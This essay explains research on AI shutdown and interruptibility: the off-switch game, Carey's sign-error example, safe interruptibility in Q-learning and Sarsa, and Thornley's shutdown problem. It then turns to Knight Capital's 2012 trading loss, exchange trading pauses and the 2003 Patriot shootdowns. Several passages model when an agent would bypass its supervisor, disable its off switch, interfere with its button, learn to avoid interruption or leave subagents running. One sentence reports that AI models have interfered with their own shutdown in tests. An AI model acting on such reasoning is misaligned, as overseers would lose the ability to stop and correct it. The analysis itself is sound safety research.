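Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, imagine a machine that is considering one action, for example deleting a folder of old files. The action has a value *U* to the person the machine works for, which is positive if deleting the files would help and negative if it would hurt. The person knows *U*. The machine has only probabilities for it, but its objective is to make the outcome as good as possible for the person. It has three options:

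- It can act immediately and bypass the person, which yields *U*. Disabling the off switch is one way to do this.
- It can switch itself off, which yields 0.
- It can propose the action and wait. The person then either allows it, which yields *U*, or switches the machine off, which yields 0.

Suppose the person allows every good action and stops every bad one. Deferring then yields max(*U*, 0), which is *U* when *U* is positive and 0 when it is negative. The machine has only a probability distribution over *U*, so it has to compare expected values, which are averages weighted by probability. The expected value of deferring is E[max(*U*, 0)].

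If the machine doesn't ask, the best it can do is act when E[*U*] is positive and switch off otherwise, which is worth max(E[*U*], 0). But max(*U*, 0) is never smaller than *U* and never smaller than 0, so its average can't be smaller than either alternative:

E[max(*U*, 0)] ≥ max(E[*U*], 0).

Deferring to a perfect judge therefore never leaves the machine worse off in this model, and it is strictly better whenever the machine assigns some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad. The person's choice reveals whether *U* is positive, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this result to a standard theorem that free information never makes a decision worse on average.

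As a hypothetical example, let *U* be +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, and switching off is worth 0. Deferring to a perfect judge is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, which is 4 more than acting, even though the machine's own estimate favours acting over switching off. If the machine were certain that *U* was +10, it would gain nothing by deferring, because both acting and deferring would be worth 10.

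### When the person makes mistakes

The people who supervise real systems are far from perfect judges, as the error rates in experiments show. Suppose the person in the example makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, whether the action is good or bad. Deferring is then worth

0.6 × (1 − *e*) × 10 − 0.4 × *e* × 10 = 6 − 10*e*.

For this to be better than acting, *e* must be below 0.4, which is also how often the machine would be wrong if it always acted. When gains and losses are the same size and the machine would otherwise act, deferring is better only if the person errs less often than the machine would alone. A machine that is 95% sure of its action would do better to bypass anyone who errs more than 5% of the time.

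The value of deferring also depends on the kind of error the person makes. If the person allows all good actions but also allows bad ones with probability *b*, deferring is worth 6 − 4*b*. If *b* = 1, the person allows everything and deferring is worth 2, the same as acting. If the person stops all bad actions but also blocks good ones with probability *g*, deferring is worth 6 − 6*g*, which is worse than acting once *g* exceeds two thirds.

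| Person | Value of deferring | Compared with acting (2) |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect judge | 6 | Better |
| Errs 20% of the time either way | 4 | Better |
| Errs 40% of the time either way | 2 | Equal |
| Tosses a coin | 1 | Worse |
| Allows everything | 2 | Equal |
| Blocks everything | 0 | Worse |

A machine has no reason to defer to a supervisor who approves every request, but also no reason to avoid asking, at least if asking carries no penalty. If the supervisor blocks too much, the machine has a reason to bypass them. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) shows that the same calculation works for any probabilities the machine may assign to values of *U*, and any rates of human error on good and bad actions.

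Hadfield-Menell and colleagues analysed a person who errs mostly when little is at stake, and a machine whose belief about *U* follows a bell curve with mean *μ* and variance *σ*². They found that the advantage of deferring over the machine's best alternative is

*σ*² × (average slope) − |*μ*| × (probability of a correction).

The slope is how quickly the person becomes more likely to allow an action as its value rises, so it roughly measures their judgement. A correction is a choice by the person that differs from what the machine would have done. The second term is the machine's expected loss if corrections came at random. Deferring is therefore most attractive when the machine is very uncertain and the person's choices track the value of the action. The paper's example of the opposite case is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car's task is clear and the toddler's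 judgement is poor, so it would be irresponsible to offer the child an off switch.

A designer might try to make the machine defer more by making it less certain than the evidence warrants, but this makes the machine less useful. Suppose the action is good 95% of the time, but the designer sets the machine's estimate at 50%, and the person errs 20% of the time whether the action is good or bad. The machine will ask the person, and the result will be worth 7.5 on average, compared with 9 if it had acted without asking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this loss grows when the machine has more actions to choose from. They concluded that an overconfident machine is hard to correct and an underconfident one is ineffective.

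### A machine with the wrong objective

The argument for deference assumes that the machine's probabilities are sensible. But people usually want to switch a machine off because something is wrong with it, and the fault may be in those probabilities. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) makes this objection with an example in which a programmer may have got a plus or minus sign wrong.

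In Carey's example, an action is worth either 2 or −50 to the person, with equal probability, and only the person knows which. There is a 10% chance that the machine has the sign error, in which case it calculates the two possible values as 2 and 54. Both are positive, so the machine rates the action as good whatever the person orders, and it ignores an order to shut down. There is a 5% chance that the machine has the error and the action is harmful, which would lose the person 50, so the average loss is 2.5. The person can never gain more than 2, so the machine does more harm than good on average, whatever orders they give.

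In Carey's example, hard-coding the machine to obey a shutdown command, whatever its calculations, prevents the loss as long as the machine can't avoid the situation in which the command applies. The person can order a safer action worth 1 and shut the machine down if it does something else, for an average of 0.9. If the machine can avoid that situation, the faulty version does so and the loss returns.

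Designers could also reward the machine for shutting down. If the reward is large, a machine with no fault will shut down too and accomplish nothing. "Utility indifference" sets the reward equal to what the machine would expect to get by continuing, so it has no reason to favour either outcome. Carey shows that a simple version of this method works if bypassing the button leaves the machine slightly worse off than leaving it alone, but fails if bypassing it brings even a trivial benefit, such as spare parts from the button.

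Carey prefers designs in which shutdown depends on one small, verified component rather than on the correctness of everything the machine has learned. For a software agent, this could be a separate program that revokes the agent's passwords and that the agent has no permission to modify. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that, under its assumptions, no single reward can satisfy all five of a well-known set of criteria for systems that accept correction. It instead proposes several separate objectives in a strict order, with safety objectives ahead of the task, so that the machine would not weigh a shutdown order against the value of finishing its work.

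*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) notes a debate about whether it is desirable or a flaw that a machine defers only when a person's order seems informative. The toddler example suggests it is desirable. But after a malfunction, the machine's estimate of when to obey may itself be faulty, so Carey's case for an independent stop is more persuasive. Judgements about who may use the switch belong in the access rules, which people can set before a fault occurs.

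The original game also assumes that the supervisor knows everything relevant about the action. In practice, an agent may have read a log showing that two files are identical, while its supervisor sees only a request to delete one. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) studies cases where each side has private information. It finds that giving either side more information can make the agent defer more or less. Better dashboards for supervisors are still a good idea, but in this model they don't necessarily make an agent more likely to wait for approval.

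Obeying a shutdown command also doesn't guarantee that the whole system stops. The formal model in *Human Control* (2023) separates the machine's decision to obey from whether the machine and any subagents have actually shut down. An agent that has started subagents on other servers could exit on command and leave them running.

### How interruptions change what a system learns

The off-switch game models whether a machine has a reason to permit one interruption. A different problem arises when people repeatedly interrupt a system that is still learning. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions and adjusts its behaviour according to the rewards that follow. If interruptions reduce its rewards, it may learn to avoid being interrupted.

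Orseau and Armstrong, in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), give the example of a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and a person then has to shut down the robot and bring it in. These interruptions reduce the average reward for working outside to 0.5, ignoring the time it takes to go out, so the robot learns to stay indoors even though the person only meant to keep it dry.

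"Safely Interruptible Agents" treats an interruption as a temporary change in the robot's own behaviour instead of an event in its surroundings. During the interruption, the robot follows substitute instructions, such as "stop moving". The paper calls a system safely interruptible if, despite the interruptions, it eventually learns what would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again.

Whether this works depends on the learning rule. Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard rules that estimate the value of each action from its immediate reward plus the value of what comes next. They differ in the second part:

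- Q-learning uses the value of the *best* next action, whatever the system actually did.
- Sarsa uses the value of the next action that the system *actually took*.

Suppose the robot goes outside and a person makes it stop. Q-learning credits going outside with the value of carrying a box, because that was the best available action. Sarsa credits it with the value of stopping. Over many trips, with no discount for delay, Q-learning values going outside at 1 and Sarsa values it at 0.5. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and that Sarsa is not. They also show that Sarsa becomes safely interruptible if it learns from an action its normal behaviour would have produced instead of the one the interruption imposed.

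The proofs for both rules assume that the system faces a finite number of situations and can reach each one from every other. They also assume that rewards are bounded, that the learning steps shrink at a suitable rate, and that the system keeps trying every action in every situation indefinitely. The result covers only long-run behavior, so the system could still be biased after a million steps.

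The system must keep exploring indefinitely, but if people always stopped the robot at the same door, it could never learn what lies beyond it. The proof therefore lets the system ignore some interruptions while it learns, with a probability that falls towards zero. This probability can be, for example, *c*/log *t* at step *t*, where the designer chooses *c*. With *c* = 0.01 and natural logarithms, the stop command would still fail about once in 1,400 attempts after a million steps. That failure rate might be tolerable for a slow robot with a separate power switch, but not for a machine that can injure someone before the operator can try again.

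Orseau and Armstrong also proved a weaker result for an idealised agent that could learn in any deterministic environment a computer can simulate, though no real computer could run the agent. This is evidence against the idea that any sufficiently capable learner must learn to resist interruption. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) examines systems with several learners, where interruptions may change the behaviour the group learns.

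### Resuming training after a halt

When developers resume a halted training run, they have to decide what to do with the records of the interruption. If the software records that the robot tried to carry a box and ended up indoors with no reward, even a Q-learning agent will learn that carrying boxes often fails. The proof applies only if the records show that the stop replaced the robot's action.

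Orseau and Armstrong warn that simply deleting the interrupted attempts is also likely to introduce a bias. Suppose an agent tries a risky shortcut 100 times, and supervisors stop it 40 times because it is about to cause damage. If the developers delete those 40 attempts, the shortcut always works in the remaining records. Training on those records could make the agent take the shortcut more often.

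The theorem also assumes that the operator has given the system the right rewards. If the rewards favour harmful behaviour, safe interruptibility leaves the problem in place, because the system learns to act as though it will never be interrupted again. Stopping the system and resuming it unchanged does not teach it why people stopped it, so its developers have to correct the rewards before revalidation.

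Orseau and Armstrong left open whether all learning methods can be made safely interruptible. They name policy search, which adjusts a system's behaviour directly instead of first estimating the value of each action. The policy-gradient methods that developers commonly use to train language models are a form of policy search, so developers can't rely on the Q-learning result when resuming an interrupted training run. They could instead test whether the resumed system now avoids situations in which people tend to intervene, using matched tasks with and without a working stop control. If it does, they could return to a copy of the model saved before the interruptions began, though they would have to repeat some training.

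Planned halts raise another problem. Orseau and Armstrong mention a system that people interrupt every night at 2 am. Ideally, it would anticipate the interruption and finish or secure its work beforehand. A system that learns as if it will never be interrupted has no reason to prepare, so Orseau and Armstrong suggest that this case may need a completely different solution.

### Thornley's shutdown problem

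In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) asks how to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses a shutdown button, does not try to prevent or cause the button press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Each requirement is easy to meet if designers give up the others. For instance, an agent that does nothing will not interfere with its button.

The problem concerns agents powerful enough to interfere. Thornley contrasts them with MuZero, a game-playing system from DeepMind, which has no means of preventing its operators from turning it off. Thornley proves three theorems about agents with consistent preferences, where a preference describes how an agent chooses and need not involve any feeling:

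1. An agent that prefers the outcome in which the button stays unpressed will try to prevent its pressing, and one that prefers the opposite will try to cause it.
2. An agent that discriminates between outcomes finely enough to be useful will often have one of these preferences.
3. An agent patient enough to be useful will accept costs now to influence the button later, and the more patient it is, the higher the costs it will accept.

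A simple case illustrates the first and third theorems. Suppose an agent's plan is worth 10 if it keeps running and 0 if someone presses the button. The chance of a press is 50% if the agent leaves the button alone and 10% if it interferes. Leaving the button alone is worth 5 on average and interfering is worth 9, so the agent would interfere even if doing so reduced that value by 3. Thornley's proofs also cover some agents that don't maximise an average in this way. Thornley also means the theorems to guide designers, because an agent that reliably leaves its button alone must violate at least one of their conditions.

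Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that the first theorem describes an agent that nobody has asked to stop. A request to stop is evidence that continuing would be harmful, so it should lower the agent's estimate of its plan's value. If the plan now looks worth −10, the agent in the example does better with the button pressed. The off-switch game uses the same reasoning and has the same weakness, because an agent with Carey's sign error would not revise its estimate. Thorstad accepts that some agents might badly misunderstand human preferences or be indifferent to them, but argues that anyone who predicts a catastrophe on this basis has to defend that assumption. Some AI models have interfered with their own shutdown in tests, but Thorstad considers this evidence too limited to show that future systems would do so when a catastrophe was at stake.

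Thornley and several colleagues have since worked on agents with no preference between a longer and a shorter run. Such an agent compares plans only if they last equally long, so it has no reason to extend its run. According to Thorstad, agents trained this way in small grid-based games came close to the ideal, choosing almost evenly among the possible game lengths and collecting nearly as many coins as possible in the time they had.

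Thorstad objects that a longer run is often better for the people the agent serves. If a short game offered one coin and a long one offered 100, an agent indifferent to run length would choose each half the time and collect about 50 coins on average, while an ordinary agent would collect 100. This loss occurs when the agent controls how long it runs. If a person sets the length instead, the agent can still do its best within that time, and the person can extend the run when more time would be worthwhile.

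## Knight Capital's runaway trading in 2012 and the automatic pauses of stock exchanges

Software can run for far too long even if it has no goals and no way to resist a shutdown. On 1 August 2012, an order router at Knight Capital, a large US stockbroker, bought and sold shares by mistake for about 45 minutes. The trades cost Knight more than $460 million.

*In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order that settled the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) case against the firm, gives the detailed account of that morning. Knight accepted the settlement without admitting or denying the findings.

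### Old code on the eighth server

Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. Its router, SMARS, received "parent" orders from the rest of Knight's software and sent smaller "child" orders to exchanges. For instance, it might fill a customer's order for 1,000 shares with ten child orders of 100 each. Once the exchanges had filled the parent order, the router was supposed to stop sending child orders.

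Knight updated SMARS because the New York Stock Exchange was launching a programme for small investors' orders on 1 August. The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting on an order, that had once activated a function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005, Knight moved the part of the code that counted how many shares of a parent order the exchanges had filled, and did not retest Power Peg afterwards. Power Peg could still run, but after that change it would keep sending child orders even when the parent order was full.

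Starting on 27 July, Knight installed the new code on eight servers, a few at a time, but a technician missed the last one. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure that required a check. Installing the code in stages gave little protection, presumably because the orders that would expose the mistake did not arrive until the programme began on 1 August. Seven servers processed those orders correctly, but the flag started Power Peg on the eighth.

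### Ninety minutes of warnings

The first sign of the fault came at about 8:01 am, after some orders for early trading had reached the router. An internal system began to email a group of Knight employees about an error, "Power Peg disabled", and sent 97 of these emails before the market opened at 9:30. The emails named both the router and the old function, which was most of the information needed to diagnose the fault. But Knight had not designed them as alerts, and its staff generally did not review them as they arrived. Nobody acted on them before the opening or used them afterwards to find the fault.

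Knight therefore had almost an hour and a half to respond before the unwanted trading began. Someone who read one of the emails at 8:30 would have had an hour to investigate, and could have kept the router out of the market if they needed longer. That time passed before anyone at Knight had completed the first step of an override, which is to detect that something is wrong.

### A repair that spread the fault

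When the market opened, senior staff saw a large volume of positions building up in the 33 Account, an internal account that temporarily held trades Knight's systems could not match to an unfilled order. The account also held positions from other sources, so the staff couldn't quickly tell where the new ones came from. Knight's main risk monitor showed positions only after the trades had happened and raised no alarms. It did not display each account's limits, so whoever was watching had to remember them, and its figures lagged when trading was heavy.

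Knight had no procedures to guide its staff through such an incident. Its technology team looked for the fault while the router kept trading, and at one point removed the new code from the seven servers that had it. Undoing the latest change is often a sensible first response, and the trouble had begun on the new code's first day of real use, but those seven servers needed the new code to handle the flag correctly. Without it, further incoming orders activated Power Peg there too. If the eight servers received equal numbers of orders, the share that went wrong rose from one in eight to all of them.

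Knight's team intervened while most of the loss may still have been avoidable, but it acted on a wrong diagnosis. It could have disconnected the router from the market without a diagnosis. The SEC concluded that Knight's technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. Without such guidance, an engineer who disconnects the router has to answer for every customer order the firm then fails to execute, so another attempt at a repair can look safer.

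By the time Knight stopped the orders, the router had turned 212 parent orders into millions of child orders. These led to 4 million executions, or nearly 1,500 a second, for more than 397 million shares in 154 stocks. Knight had made net purchases of about $3.5 billion in 80 of the stocks and net sales of about $3.15 billion in the other 74. In 37 stocks, Knight's trades made up more than half the volume and the price moved by more than 10%, so some other investors got worse prices than they otherwise would have, and some got better ones. The SEC's order does not explain how Knight stopped the router.

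### What an earlier halt would have saved

Knight Capital lost $460 million in 45 minutes, an average of about $10.2 million a minute. If the loss had grown at a constant rate, halting trading one minute earlier would have prevented about $10.2 million of it.

| Router halted after | Loss by then | Loss avoided |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | $10 million | $450 million |
| 5 minutes | $51 million | $409 million |
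| 15 minutes | $153 million | $307 million |
| 45 minutes | $460 million | None |

Knight probably did not lose money at a constant rate. Removing the new code made the problem worse partway through, so the minutes before that may have cost less than the average. Large positions are also harder to sell without moving the price. For both reasons, an early halt might have saved even more than the table shows. However, a halt would not have undone the trades the router had already made, and Knight would still have had to sell those shares at whatever price it could find.

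Software could have stopped the router much sooner than a person. Knight had set a limit of $2 million on the 33 Account, but no automatic control enforced it. Knight's unwanted positions, counting purchases and sales together, grew by an average of $148 million a minute. At that rate, the account would have passed its limit in about a second. A limit that low might also have interrupted ordinary business, because the account had other uses. A hypothetical firm-wide limit of $200 million would still have stopped the router after about 81 seconds and a loss of $14 million. Knight already had a similar control elsewhere, which automatically shut down certain strategies of one trading group when they exceeded their profit-and-loss limits.

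### Five seconds on 6 May 2010

An automatic halt had helped end the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, a market-wide plunge two years before Knight's loss. The staffs of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, released their joint findings that September, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*.

The crash involved the E-Mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 index of large US companies. Drum's *What Caused Flash Crash* (2010) reports that regulators traced the plunge to a single firm's aggressive attempt to hedge its investments and found no market manipulation. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* gives the regulators' figures. The firm sold about 35,000 contracts between 2:32 and 2:45 pm. In that time, sellers of its kind, who were trading to change their investments rather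 than to profit from brief price differences, sold about 80,000 contracts net, while buyers of the same kind bought only about 50,000.

At 2:45:28, a mechanism called Stop Logic paused E-Mini trading for five seconds at CME Group, which runs the exchange where the contract trades. Selling pressure eased, buyers returned and prices stabilised. The E-Mini then began to recover, followed by a large fund that tracks the same index. The firm's program kept selling until 2:51, by which time the market was rising.

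A five-second pause is too short for a person to work out what has gone wrong, but trading programs can respond in that time. CME Group (2010) credits the pause with giving traders a chance to enter, change or cancel orders. CME has an interest in making its mechanism look good, but slides for a joint meeting with the CFTC, published by the SEC (2010), also date the start of the rebound to the pause. This evidence is only the timing of events in a single case, and prices might have turned without the pause. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that an advisory committee to the two regulators thought the pause had worked well, but that five seconds could be too short if major news were moving the market.

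Trading restarted successfully after the five-second pause even though nobody had repaired anything. The immediate problem was a shortage of buyers, which could correct itself once they had time to respond. Knight's router had a software defect, so it would have resumed with the same defect after a five-second pause.

### How a stock pauses and reopens

The CME pause covered one futures market, but individual shares also had a crisis that afternoon. Exchanges responded with a pilot programme of circuit breakers for single stocks. In April 2011, they proposed replacing it with a system called limit up-limit down, according to the SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving the Eighteenth Amendment* (2019). The new system began operating in April 2013, eight months after Knight's loss, and the SEC made it permanent in 2019.

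The plan's 2026 text, which the SEC published with a proposal for overnight trading, sets out the steps for ordinary trading hours:

1. Data processors calculate a reference price for each stock, which is the average price of its trades over the previous five minutes. They update it only when the average has moved by at least 1%, and each reference price stays in force for at least 30 seconds.
2. The processors set a price band above and below the reference price. For stocks above $3, the bands are 5% away for large companies and some funds, and 10% away for most others. Cheaper stocks have wider bands, and many bands double in the last 25 minutes of the day.
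3. Exchanges and other trading venues must have procedures to prevent trades outside the bands.
4. If the lowest price that any seller asks falls to the lower band, or the highest price that any buyer bids rises to the upper band, the stock enters a "limit state". It leaves this state if traders execute or cancel all the orders at the band within 15 seconds.
5. Otherwise, the exchange where the stock has its main listing declares a pause. Trading in the stock stops at every venue, but buyers and sellers can still post orders.
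6. After five minutes, the listing exchange tries to reopen the stock with an auction, which matches the waiting orders at a single price. The pause ends when it reports that price, which normally becomes the new reference price.

The LULD Plan's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) gives the example of a large company's stock with a reference price of $25 and price bands at $23.75 and $26.25. If sellers are asking $23.75 and buyers don't take all their offers within 15 seconds, trading in the stock pauses.

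The auction also has price limits, called collars. In Nasdaq's procedure, as the SEC describes it, if the auction price would fall outside the collars, the exchange widens them and waits another five minutes, repeating this until the price falls inside. Other venues cannot resume trading in the stock without new price bands, so they normally have to wait for the listing exchange. If a technical fault prevents that exchange from reopening the stock, the processors can issue new bands, but no sooner than ten minutes after the pause began. For the first 30 seconds, these bands are three times the usual width. If a stock is still paused in the last ten minutes of the trading day, it doesn't reopen before the close, and its listing exchange tries to hold a closing auction instead.

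Some of these conditions came from experience with bad restarts. Markets Media reports that the earlier rules sometimes had the opposite of their intended effect, because a pause made prices harder to see and kept a stock from recovering after a sharp fall. In January 2017 the SEC approved an amendment on how stocks reopen.

Pauses are now routine, averaging about 43 per trading day in 2025. The annual report lists 97,195 limit states and 10,763 pauses for that year. Pauses equaled 11.1% of limit states, so most limit states ended without one. With interventions this frequent, the system could hardly wait for a person to investigate each case.

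Exchanges will not use automatic pauses in overnight trading, which is due to start on 6 December 2026. Under the SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026), each stock will instead trade within fixed price bands from 9 pm to 4 am. The bands will generally be 20% below the lower, and 20% above the higher, of the official closing price and the last price at 7:45 pm. For example, a stock that closes at $50 and trades at $52 at 7:45 can trade between $40 and $62.40 that night. The listing exchange may still halt a stock at its discretion, but the stock then stays halted until the overnight session ends. The SEC's reason is that there will probably be more buyers and sellers in the next session.

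### A restart that tests prices

All of these reopening rules check whether buyers and sellers can agree on an orderly price, but not why the price moved or whether the firm whose software caused the move has fixed the software. Suppose a broker's faulty router keeps buying a stock with a reference price of $25 until the best bid reaches $26.25 and the stock pauses. The router can keep posting orders during the pause, which may influence the auction. If the stock reopens at $26.20, its new bands are $24.89 and $27.51, and the router can push the price up further. It can also keep trading in every stock that hasn't paused.

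These rules might have done little to limit Knight's losses even if they had been in force. The bands follow the average price over the last five minutes, so a fault that moves prices gradually may never reach them. A stock that rises 10% steadily over 45 minutes moves only about 1% in any five minutes, well inside a 5% band. Some of the stocks Knight traded may have moved abruptly enough to trigger a pause, but Knight would have kept losing money on the rest.

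This division of labour is reasonable because an exchange can see orders and prices but cannot inspect each broker's code. Somebody else therefore has to check the software.

### What brokers must do, and what the SEC required of Knight

That responsibility falls mainly on brokers. The SEC adopted the Market Access Rule in November 2010 for brokers with access to exchanges and other trading venues. As the SEC applied it to Knight in 2013, the rule requires controls that are "reasonably designed" to block orders from reaching the market if they would exceed preset credit or capital limits. Brokers must also have controls against erroneous orders, such as apparent duplicates or orders with an abnormal price or size. They must document their controls and supervisory procedures and review them at least once a year. The chief executive must certify each year that the controls and procedures comply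 with the rule.

Knight's controls fell short of this on 1 August. The firm did not compare the orders leaving SMARS with those entering it, a check that would have shown millions of orders coming out for 212 going in. Its chief executive had signed a certificate that March, but because of a drafting error it stated only that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule. The case was the SEC's first enforcement action under the rule, according to its press release on the settlement. The penalty was $12 million (SEC (2013)), about as much as the router had lost every 70 seconds on average.

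Knight had also missed an earlier chance to correct its controls. In October 2011, one of its trading desks mistakenly kept using data from a weekend test when the market opened on Monday, and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight restricted that system to market hours, made it stop quoting prices after a trade, and added an item to a checklist. It did not ask whether its other systems could also send erroneous orders. The SEC criticised these changes as a narrow response aimed at preventing the exact same problem from recurring. Restarting after August 2012 with only the missing code copied to the eighth server would have had the same weakness, because another mistake could still have caused the router to send unlimited orders.

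The settlement addressed that wider weakness. Knight had to hire an independent consultant, whom the SEC's staff could reject, to examine how it developed and installed software, how its order routers worked, whether its capital limits blocked orders automatically, and how it responded to incidents. Knight could propose alternatives to the consultant's recommendations, but had to follow the original recommendations if the two could not agree. The consultant then had to certify that Knight had made the changes and that its controls were reasonably designed, and had to review within another 180 days how they were working in practice. Knight paid for the consultant's work but could not dismiss the consultant without the SEC staff's approval. The consultant had to agree not to take other work from Knight for two years afterwards.

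This is close to a full revalidation by an examiner the firm could not easily pressure. However, the SEC issued its order on 16 October 2013, more than 14 months after the incident, and did not require the consultant's approval before Knight could send orders to the market. None of the provisions cited against Knight specifies what a broker must demonstrate before it reconnects a system that has malfunctioned, so that decision was left to Knight.

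## The Patriot missile shootdowns of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot air defence system shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three people. After the first shootdown, commanders kept the system in service but restricted its launchers, apparently so that someone would check again before it fired. Ten days later, an officer lifted that restriction without realising that a missile would launch.

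### How a Patriot battery picks a target and fires

A Patriot battery has a radar, missile launchers and a control station for the crew, and it reports to a battalion headquarters that coordinates several batteries. The battery's computer classifies each object on the radar by its flight path and other characteristics, including whether it answers an "identification friend or foe" (IFF) signal. Friendly aircraft carry equipment that answers automatically with a code. If that equipment fails, the battery receives no answer, just as it would from an enemy missile.

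Hawley (2017) explains in *Patriot Wars* that in semi-automatic mode the system fires only if an operator authorises it (the crew is "in the loop"), whereas in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it (the crew is "on the loop"). An operator can still abort a missile in flight. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory with more than 35 years' experience of such systems, complains that automatic mode is mostly all or nothing, with few points at which the crew can influence an engagement.

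The logic of Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an earlier system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, where the sky is more cluttered and misidentification is more likely. When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it therefore told crews not to use automatic mode. Later upgrades let Patriot engage short-range ballistic missiles, which arrive too fast for a person to approve each step, and crews switched to automatic mode against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991. Hawley thinks the Army trusted the mode far too much after that war. The Army then cut training and staffed its crews with less experienced soldiers.

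The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, counted about 41,000 coalition sorties over 30 days in 2003, and nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that Patriot units engaged. It judged eight of those nine engagements successful and the ninth probably successful. Patriot units also shot down two friendly aircraft, or about one for every 20,500 sorties. Those two aircraft made up almost a fifth of the eleven targets the units engaged.

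### The Tornado on 23 March

The first aircraft was a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the British inquiry, the pilot had just begun to descend when the missile struck at 2:48 am local time. The Patriot crew had been watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol on their display indicated an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar, coming straight towards them. They sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query and got no answer. They had about one minute to decide whether to fire, and they did. The pilot and navigator died instantly. Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Panavia Tornado GR Mk 4A ZG710, Sunday 23 March 2003* names them as Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams.

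The crew had a minute, much longer than a fast software agent might allow, but almost nothing to check the display against. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture. Nobody had loaded the codes for the unencrypted IFF that all coalition aircraft used. The battery's encrypted IFF was working, but the Tornado's equipment had a fault, most likely a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit. The computer's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles covered those from all over the world rather than only the ones Iraq was known to have, and the descending jet matched them.

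The inquiry concluded that if the crew had held their fire, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But waiting would have risked the crew's lives if the display was right, and the Army had trained them to react quickly and trust the system. The inquiry criticised the rules for self-defence but found that the crew had complied with them.

Accounts differ on how much time the operator had. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, an essay in favour of minimum decision times, puts the time between detection and impact at less than ten seconds. The inquiry's figure of about a minute is more credible because the British investigators had the aircraft's data recorder and statements from American witnesses.

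It is also unclear whether the crew approved the launch or failed to prevent it. The Ministry of Defence says the crew decided to engage and launched the missile. Hawley traces both shootdowns to the Army's reliance on automatic mode, and the Defense Science Board calls the operating protocol "largely automatic". If the battery was in automatic mode, the crew would have had to intervene to stop the launch, and nothing on their display gave them a reason to do so.

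### Ten days with the launchers on standby

According to Hawley, batteries switched their launchers to standby after the loss of the Tornado. The system could stay in automatic mode and keep classifying targets, but no missile would launch until someone returned a launcher to ready.

This partial halt changed when a Patriot could fire but did not fix how the computer decided what was hostile. Loading the missing IFF codes could have been quick, but the larger problems took much longer to address. The Ministry of Defence published its findings in May 2004, and in January 2005 the Defense Science Board was still calling for changes to Patriot's software, displays and training. Switching the batteries off altogether would not have been safe either, because they were there to protect troops from real missiles.

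The restriction nominally put a person back in the loop, but when a battery was in automatic mode with a target on its display, the command that prepared a launcher also made it fire.

### The F/A-18 on 2 April

On 2 April the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist, a false track that Hawley attributes to electromagnetic interference. The tactical director, an officer at the battalion's command post, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," intending only to prepare to engage. But the batteries under him were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, which he either did not know or had forgotten, so the first available launcher fired. The missile used its own seeker for the last part of the flight and homed in on a US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot, whom Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* names as Lieutenant Nathan White.

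Returning the launchers to ready was in effect a restart, and the director ordered it during an apparent attack. His evidence that it was necessary came from the same automatic classification that the standby order was supposed to check. A repair based on the Tornado shootdown would not have been enough either. Narrower criteria for anti-radiation missiles, for instance, would not have prevented the false detection of a ballistic missile. Knight Capital's earlier fixes to one of its trading systems had been similarly narrow.

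The Defense Science Board's summary says that the system classified the aircraft itself as an attacking ballistic missile, whereas in Hawley's account the system classified a phantom and the aircraft was in the wrong place. The difference affects the remedy, because working IFF can protect an aircraft that the radar has mistaken for a missile, but a phantom has no equipment to answer an IFF query. The Board cautions that investigators often had too little data to establish exact causes, and its full report is classified.

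An Army board of inquiry recommended a formal reprimand for the tactical director for not stopping the engagement, holding that he had enough evidence to do so after the launch. Hawley calls this an obvious case of hindsight bias, and I find his objection persuasive. The director would have had to realise that his order had caused a launch, doubt the track that had prompted the order, and then abort before the missile arrived. Hawley believes the launch crew did not even know for certain that they had engaged an aircraft.

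### Who could fire afterwards

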